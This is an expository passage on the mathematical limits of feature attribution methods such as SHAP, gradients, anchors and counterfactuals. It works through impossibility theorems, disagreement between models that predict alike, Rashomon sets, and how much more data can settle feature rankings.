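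Correlated features can make SHAP values uninformative even for simple functions. Günther and colleagues give an example with two features that are always equal and functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid. All the data lie on the diagonal, but the interventional SHAP values also depend on the functions' outputs in cells away from it. Adjusting those outputs can therefore give the same SHAP values to functions that make quite different predictions on the data. If the data cover the whole grid, SHAP values are informative, but the proof needs n to be at least the number of cells minus one, which is 99,999 for five features with ten intervals each.

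"Uninformative" has a narrow meaning here, because the theorem rules out conclusions about particular other inputs but not every conclusion about the model as a whole. Suppose the SHAP values imply that a deep tree's average output is 0.9, on a scale from −1 to 1. The output can then be negative for at most 10 per cent of inputs, which an auditor may well want to know. The Rademacher complexity is still 1, because the tree could have any outputs on a given finite sample.

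### When is a gradient informative?

A gradient describes a model only very close to an input. The function x + 0.001·sin(100,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, yet its slope ranges from −99 to 101. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for linear functions with small wiggles like these. The same holds for bounded differentiable functions and for bounded polynomials of unlimited degree.

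Limiting the size of the gradient to some α is not enough to make it informative. The gradient must also change slowly, so that for some β and all inputs x and y,

‖∇F(x) − ∇F(y)‖ ≤ β · ‖x − y‖.

At a distance r from x₀, the output can then differ from the linear prediction by at most βr²/2. Suppose a model has one feature, α = 5 and β = 2, and its gradient at x₀ is 0. The table shows how far the output can move from F(x₀):

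| Distance from x₀ | Without knowing the gradient | Knowing the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 25 | 18.75 |

Linear models are the case β = 0, and as β grows without limit the class approaches all differentiable functions. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not determine how small β must be for an explanation to be useful in practice.

### Making explanations informative

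One remedy is for the developer to disclose a property of the model, such as a depth limit or a value of β. Another is to add a guarantee to the explanation itself. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for all functions with bounded gradients if the developer also states a radius around x₀ within which the gradient changes at no more than a given rate.

An explanation can also describe a whole region. An anchor is a rule, such as "income is at least 20,000 and there are no arrears", together with its precision, the share of inputs satisfying the rule that have the same predicted class as x₀. Even at 99 per cent precision, a deep tree can fit any labels on a random sample inside the region, because the boxes it assigns to the opposite class can be small enough to fit into the remaining 1 per cent. A precision of 100 per cent rules out such boxes.

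A counterfactual explanation gives an input that the model assigns to a different class from the original. If this is guaranteed to be the nearest such input, we know that the model assigns every closer input to the original class. Without that guarantee, we learn only the model's prediction at one more point.

| Explanation | Is it informative without limits on the model? | A sufficient condition |
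|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | Limits on the gradient and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP values | No | Depth limit for trees |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | No | Depth limit for trees |
| Anchor with precision 100% | Yes, for trees of any depth | The rule covers a positive share of the data |
| Any input with a different class | No | Depth limit for trees |
| Nearest input with a different class | Yes, for trees and for continuous functions | – |

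Practical counterfactual tools usually search for a close input without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. For a tree, a computer can find the nearest input of another class by measuring the distance to every leaf of that class. The tests on the path to a leaf also form an anchor with 100 per cent precision. So a deep tree with uninformative SHAP values can still have other explanations that are informative and easy to compute.

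Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods for explaining single predictions suit auditing or high-risk uses, including under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which concerns the right to an explanation. Their theorems support this doubt when the people receiving the explanation know little about the model. Disclosing a depth limit would change the mathematical result, but recipients would need some way to check the limit.

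### Can the scores answer a specific question?

Many people use attributions to answer specific questions about a model rather than to identify the function it computes. A loan applicant may want to know whether raising a feature would raise the score, which researchers call recourse. A hospital may want to know whether a model responds to a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for moderately rich model classes, SHAP and similar methods cannot guarantee better answers than guessing.

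The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for efficiency. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies each component by the change in that feature.

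The user sees only the scores and must choose between two hypotheses about what happens when feature j moves by up to δ from its current value, for example that the output rises or that it falls. Specificity is the user's lowest chance of being right among models for which the first hypothesis is true. Sensitivity is the lowest chance among models for which the second is true. A coin toss achieves 1/2 for both, and always choosing the first hypothesis achieves 1 and 0. The theorem states that

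specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

for every way of using the scores.

Three models with one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, show why:

| Model | Output for x up to 1/2 | Output for x above 1/2 | Effect of raising x from 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | Output rises |
| B | 3x − 1/2 | 3/2 − x | Output falls |
| C | 2x − 1/4 | 3/4 | No change |

At x = 3/4, all three models output 3/4, and their average output is 1/2. Completeness therefore gives the feature a score of 1/4 in each model. A positive score does not show that raising the feature would raise the output, or even that a small change in the feature would affect it.

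The general proof likewise fixes the model's behaviour near the input and adjusts the function further away until the average produces the desired score. This requires a moderately rich class, meaning one that contains functions with either of the two behaviours near the input and suitable piecewise linear continuations elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size qualify. The data must also include feature values outside the neighbourhood, because otherwise changes there would not affect the average.

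The theorem does not apply to linear models because their slope near the input is the same as their slope everywhere else. If we know that the model in the example is linear, only A is possible, and the score of 1/4 at a distance of 1/4 from the average implies a slope of 1.

The theorem does not directly cover trees, since their outputs jump, but the same problem occurs in very small ones. Consider two trees with one feature, again spread evenly between 0 and 1:

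| Tree | Below 0.6 | From 0.6 to 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Falling | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both trees have an average output of 0.3, so both have a SHAP value of 0.2 at x = 0.7. Raising the feature above 0.8 doubles one tree's output and reduces the other's to 0. Both trees have depth 2, so their SHAP values are informative in Günther and colleagues' sense for large enough n, but they do not answer the applicant's question. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

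### Does this happen with trained models?

The theorem is a worst-case result, because specificity and sensitivity depend on the least favourable model in each group. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider averages over models. One of their examples is F(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. The slope there is 2a − 1. If the baseline distribution has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, completeness gives a score of 0.4a − 1. The score and the slope have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which has a probability of about 30 per cent.

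For this kind of model, Bilodeau and colleagues give an error rate between 25 and 50 per cent. That range holds for baselines with a mean of 0, but not for every baseline their statement allows. With a single baseline value of 0.8, for example, the signs differ only about 2 per cent of the time.

They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. To find the correct answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the outputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. SmoothGrad averages gradients over nearby inputs, and LIME fits a linear model near the input. On images, every method was close to guessing.

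These results suggest that the problem extends beyond specially constructed functions. But the SHAP scores in the experiments were estimates, and for images the software masked groups of pixels instead of single ones, so some of the errors may come from the estimation.

The success of gradients on tabular data is compatible with Günther and colleagues' results. A gradient describes how a model's output responds to very small changes in its input, and a model trained on tabular data may be smooth enough for that description to hold over somewhat larger changes. This isn't guaranteed without a limit on how fast the gradient changes.

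Changing the axioms does not necessarily help. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity but drop completeness, and build attributions from functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside. In their basic version, a feature's score is the average output when that feature has its current value and the others vary uniformly. If a model has only one feature, this average is the prediction, so the feature scores 3/4 in models A, B and C, and the scores still do not show which way the output would move.

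### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To test whether a model ignores a feature, we can try n random values within a distance δ and see whether the output changes. Suppose the output cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature, and we want to detect any change of at least ε. They show that this test never wrongly reports a change and detects a real one with probability at least

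1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 50 runs detect the change more than 99 per cent of the time. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a relevant change more than 90 per cent of the time.

For tractable models, we can find the exact answer without random tests. A linear model's weight gives it directly, and for a tree we can discard branches, as when checking a sufficient reason. This takes less work than computing SHAP values.

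### When an irrelevant feature gets the larger score

We can also judge an attribution using sufficient reasons. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature can have a larger SHAP value than a relevant one, even in a tree with three leaves.

Suppose a tree outputs 1 when x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 4 if x₂ = 0 and 0 if x₂ = 1. The features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. We want to explain the output of 1 at the input (1,1). Fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees this output, so x₁ is the only subset-minimal sufficient reason and x₂ is irrelevant.

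| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 |

Learning x₁ first lowers the average by 0.5, and learning it second raises the average by 0.5, so its SHAP value is 0. Learning x₂ first lowers the average by 1, and learning it second changes nothing, so its SHAP value is −0.5.

Switching SHAP's value function from the conditional to the interventional rule does not help here, because the features are independent and both rules give the same scores. The value function is the problem when the conditional rule gives credit to a feature that the model does not use, as in Janzing and colleagues' example.

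A different value function solves the problem. Let v(S) be 1 if S is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise. Then x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. More generally, a feature can raise v only if adding it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient reason. The enlarged set then contains a subset-minimal sufficient reason that includes the feature, so an irrelevant feature always scores 0.

With this value function, trees lose much of what makes them tractable. The average output of a tree is a sum of products, one per leaf, but this v doesn't split up that way. The sufficient reasons are the hitting sets described earlier for trees, and counting them is #P-hard. The scores would also no longer add up to the difference between the output and its average.

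Another defence is that SHAP values explain something different, namely why the output is 1 when the average is 1.5. Knowing that x₂ = 1 rules out the output of 4, the only one above the average, so a negative score for x₂ is reasonable. The score of 0 for x₁ is an average over different comparisons. x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0 when compared with the input (0,1). They score −1 and −2 when compared with (0,0), and both score 0 when compared with either input that has x₁ = 1.

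This defence is sound as long as people use the scores only to answer that question. Someone who wants to keep the output at 1 might take a score of 0 to mean that x₁ is safe to change, but changing it would make the output 0.

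## Do models that predict alike get the same attributions?

Two models that give the same score to every possible input have the same interventional SHAP values, even if one is a tree and the other a neural network, because these values depend only on the model's outputs and the background data. Models that seem to predict alike may match only in their yes-or-no decisions, or only on the observed data. Their scores can then differ on some inputs, so their attributions can differ too.

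Path-dependent TreeSHAP is an exception because its scores can change when a tree's tests are rearranged. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) shows that rearranging the tests can reverse the sign of a feature's score. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* finds the same dependence on tree structure in two other methods designed for trees.

Estimated values can also vary while the model stays fixed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a test of two neural networks on a diabetes dataset. The test estimated interventional values five times for each network, using a new random background of 100 rows each time. The top three features were the same in only 77.0 per cent of comparisons between runs. A larger background sample reduces this variation, but retraining the model does not.

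### Same decisions, different scores

Suppose two features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. A tree and a linear model estimate the probability of "yes", and each answers yes if its estimate exceeds 0.5:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Tree | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| (1,0) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| (0,1) | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| (0,0) | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The tree and the linear model both output yes only for (1,1), so their decisions always agree. At the input (1,0), the tree's SHAP values are 0.15 for x₁ and −0.20 for x₂, while the linear model's are 0.20 and −0.15. The more important feature is x₂ for the tree and x₁ for the linear model.

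The two models make the same decision on every input, so they get the same attributions, 1/8 and −3/8, if we explain the decision instead of the probability. But SHAP values for a linear classifier's decision are #P-hard to compute, so people usually explain the model's score.

A tree with four leaves could also store the linear model's outputs and would then have the same SHAP values. The model class affects interventional attributions only by influencing which function training produces.

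### How often do label-matched models disagree?

Thackshanaramana (2026) measured this on 24 tabular datasets in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, a single-author preprint from March 2026. For each dataset and each of three random seeds, Thackshanaramana trained four tree ensembles (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and a logistic regression, then kept the test inputs on which all five models predicted the same label. Comparing the SHAP rankings of every pair of models on each of these inputs gave 93,510 comparisons from 9,351 cases.

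The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of comparisons, which the preprint counts as substantial disagreement. The average was 0.676 between two tree ensembles and 0.415 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. On a census dataset, XGBoost's main features for predicting income were marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age.

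The study shows that matching labels do not guarantee matching explanations, but it does not isolate the effect of model class, for several reasons:

- The models were not equivalent. All five agreed on an average of 68.3 per cent of test inputs, although the preprint's own definition requires agreement on the whole dataset. SHAP values depend on a model's average output, so differences elsewhere affect the scores even where the labels match.
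- The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP, a sampling method, for logistic regression. The preprint found little sampling noise, but its description of the setup does not specify the version of TreeSHAP or whether all scores refer to the same output scale.
- The gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement was only 0.078 with LIME, on five datasets, against 0.261 with SHAP on all 24. LIME treats every model in the same way, though it also fits a linear model near each input, which may hide real differences.

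A second experiment fixed the training data and compared XGBoost models with different random seeds. Their rank correlation was exactly 1.000 on all 20 datasets, compared with an average of 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana regards this as the central result. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed probably reproduced the same model each time. The average correlation of 0.734 between XGBoost and LightGBM better indicates how much separately built tree ensembles agree.

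The claim about model class does not fit neural networks well. In a further experiment, two networks disagreed substantially in 34.4 per cent of comparisons, close to the 40.1 per cent for trees and linear models. Thackshanaramana acknowledges this limitation. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) had already controlled for matching predictions by restricting its comparisons to inputs on which both models agreed.

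### Does the gap persist as data grow?

The preprint also claims to prove that if the true function contains an interaction between two features, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement stays above some positive constant however much data we collect. It argues first that the SHAP values of two label-matched trees converge, and then that a tree's SHAP values include an interaction term that a linear model's lack.

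The proof fails whether the SHAP values explain labels or scores. Its first step uses only the fact that the labels agree with probability approaching 1, not that the models are trees. If the SHAP values explain labels, the same argument makes a tree and a linear model converge too, which contradicts the second step. If they explain scores, matching labels are not enough, because two four-leaf trees could store the two columns of the table above.

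The presence of an interaction is also the wrong condition for deciding whether attributions will differ. Suppose the true function is x₁², which has no interaction, and x₁ is spread symmetrically around 0. A large tree can learn this function, but the best linear model gives x₁ a weight of 0, so the attributions differ. If instead the true answer is yes when exactly one of two binary features is 1, the features do interact, but no linear model can match the tree's labels on every input, so with enough data there would be no label-matched pair to compare.

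One feature's score can change sign without changing the ranking, although a further step assumes otherwise. For example, if one feature scores 5 and another changes from 0.1 to −0.1, the first still ranks higher.

The preprint extends the theorem to any two model classes that can approximate different sets of functions, and cites neural networks as an example. But sufficiently large trees and sufficiently large networks can approximate the same functions, so under the theorem's conditions the gap between them should not last. The preprint's evidence that it does last is the experiment with fixed training data, which does not test whether the gap shrinks as the amount of data grows.

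The weaker claim that models with matching decisions can have different attributions even with unlimited data is correct. If the tree's column in the table contains the true probabilities, a tree will learn them with enough data, while a linear regression will converge to the other column. Their decisions will always match, but their top features at (1,0) will always differ. Such a gap persists only if the models' scores converge to different functions whose attributions also differ.

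### Same predictions on the data, different functions

Correlated features cause a separate problem, because very different functions can have nearly the same outputs on all the data. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, give an example in which x₁ and x₂ are two noisy measurements of the same quantity, and x₃ is independent of both. All three have an average of 0. Consider two of their models:

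A(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

B(x) = 2x₁ + x₃

The outputs differ by x₁ − x₂. If each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference has a standard deviation of only 0.014. But at an input with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the closed form for linear models gives x₁ and x₂ interventional scores of 1 and 1 in model A, and 2 and 0 in model B.

The interventional rule combines feature values from different rows, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, and the models differ by 2 on those inputs. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that interventional attributions are close if the models are close on both the data and such recombined inputs. Closeness on the data alone does not guarantee close attributions.

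Under the conditional rule, models that predict alike on the data get similar attributions. The root-mean-square distance between two models' conditional SHAP values is never larger than the distance between their outputs on the data. In the example, x₁ and x₂ each score about 1 in both models. This stability requires crediting x₂ in model B, even though model B ignores it. Conditional values can also be intractable, even for a model that only outputs the value of a single feature.

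Treating x₁ and x₂ as a single player avoids having to choose between the two rules. The pair scores 2 in both models. If every group of features is independent of the others, the interventional and conditional rules give the same group scores, so the group scores are stable too. Trees remain tractable with such groups because each leaf's product has one factor per group. The scores no longer show how credit divides within a group, but the data barely determine that division.

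### Keeping only what all good models agree on

A Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose error on the data is below some limit. According to *Can we Agree?* (2023), computing such a set is NP-hard, so researchers usually sample models from it.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, trained five neural networks on 1,000 points with four features. The first two features, x₁ and x₂, had a correlation of 0.75, and the true function treated them symmetrically. The networks' typical errors on test data ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, which is small compared with the target's standard deviation of 4.91. At an input where all four features had the same value, the attributions ranked x₂ above x₁ for four networks and x₁ above x₂ for the fifth. The fifth had the second-lowest error, so there was no reason to discard it.

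Averaging the five attributions gave x₂ a score of 4.65 and x₁ a score of 3.90, which suggests a difference that the true function does not have. Laberge and colleagues instead keep only the comparisons on which every model in the Rashomon set agrees. In this example, x₁ and x₂ both rank above x₃, which ranks above x₄, but neither x₁ nor x₂ ranks above the other. The work later appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

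For linear regression, we can check all the good models without sampling. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and correlation r. Starting from the best fit, raising one weight by t and lowering the other by t increases the mean squared error by 2t²(1 − r). If we accept an increase of 0.01, t can be at most 0.07 for uncorrelated features, 0.22 for r = 0.9 and 0.71 for r = 0.99. If the best weights are 0.6 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂, x₁ has the larger weight in every accepted model when the features are uncorrelated, but not when r = 0.9.

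### Boosting, lasso and random forests

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) ask whether one fixed ranking of features can be faithful to every model that a training procedure might produce. They consider rankings by overall importance, such as a feature's average absolute SHAP value. Their main theorem is that if some models rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and order every pair of features.

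The proof takes four lines. If the fixed ranking puts feature 1 above feature 2, it is wrong for any model in which feature 2 ranks higher. The result therefore depends mainly on the assumption that such models exist. The preprint's stronger claim, that either order of two correlated features is equally likely, requires the features to be interchangeable, meaning that swapping them changes neither the data distribution nor the behaviour of the training algorithm.

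The preprint also compares how unevenly three kinds of model divide importance between such features. The ratio below is the importance of the favoured feature divided by that of the other, for a correlation of r:

| Model | Claimed ratio | Argument | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 1/(1 − r²) | The first feature chosen absorbs the shared signal, and later trees fit what is left | Derived from assumed numbers of splits |
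| Lasso | Infinite for any r above 0 | The penalty keeps one feature and drops the others | Stated without proof |
| Random forest | Approaches 1 as trees are added | Trees trained independently favour different features, and this averages out | Informal argument |

For boosting, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.26 at r = 0.9, but Caraker and colleagues measured ratios of split counts between 1.30 and 2.49 in XGBoost models, depending on tree depth. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction and add a correction that fits the shallowest trees better. They also checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but this does not test whether the assumptions about split counts hold for real models.

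The lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights, tends to choose between features that are almost copies of each other, but it does not always choose between correlated features. For example, suppose two features have variance 1, true weights of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If the lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights, both fitted weights approach 1 − λ/1.5 in large samples. For λ = 0.15, both approach 0.9.

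Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over many separately trained models. In simulations with r = 0.9, the order of correlated features flipped in 18.7 per cent of comparisons between single models and in 3.7 per cent between averages over 25 models. Interchangeable features end up tied in the average, as they should. But the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so explaining a decision by one deployed model still requires that model's own scores.

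### What can more data settle?

Linear regression shows how the answer depends on the true weights. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and correlation r, and the noise in the target also has variance 1. Over repeated samples of n rows, the difference between the two fitted weights has a variance of about 2/(n(1 − r)). The table shows how often x₂ gets the larger weight, and therefore the larger average absolute SHAP value:

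| Training rows | True weights 1.1 and 0.9, r = 0 | True weights 1.1 and 0.9, r = 0.9 | Equal true weights, any r below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 33% | 50% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.001% | 8% | 50% |
| 10,000 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | 50% |

More data settles the order if the true weights differ, though it takes ten times as many rows at a correlation of 0.9 and a hundred times as many at 0.99. If the true weights are equal, the order remains random, but the scores still converge. With 10,000 rows and r = 0.9, the fitted weights typically differ by about 0.04, so reporting the scores with their uncertainty would show that the features are practically tied.

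If two features are identical in every row, more data from the same source cannot determine how a model should divide the weight between them. Only data in which the features vary separately, for example from an experiment, could determine this.

More data also cannot make a linear model and a tree agree if the true function is not linear, because they converge to different functions. A larger dataset makes each model's attributions more reproducible, so their disagreement becomes more consistent.
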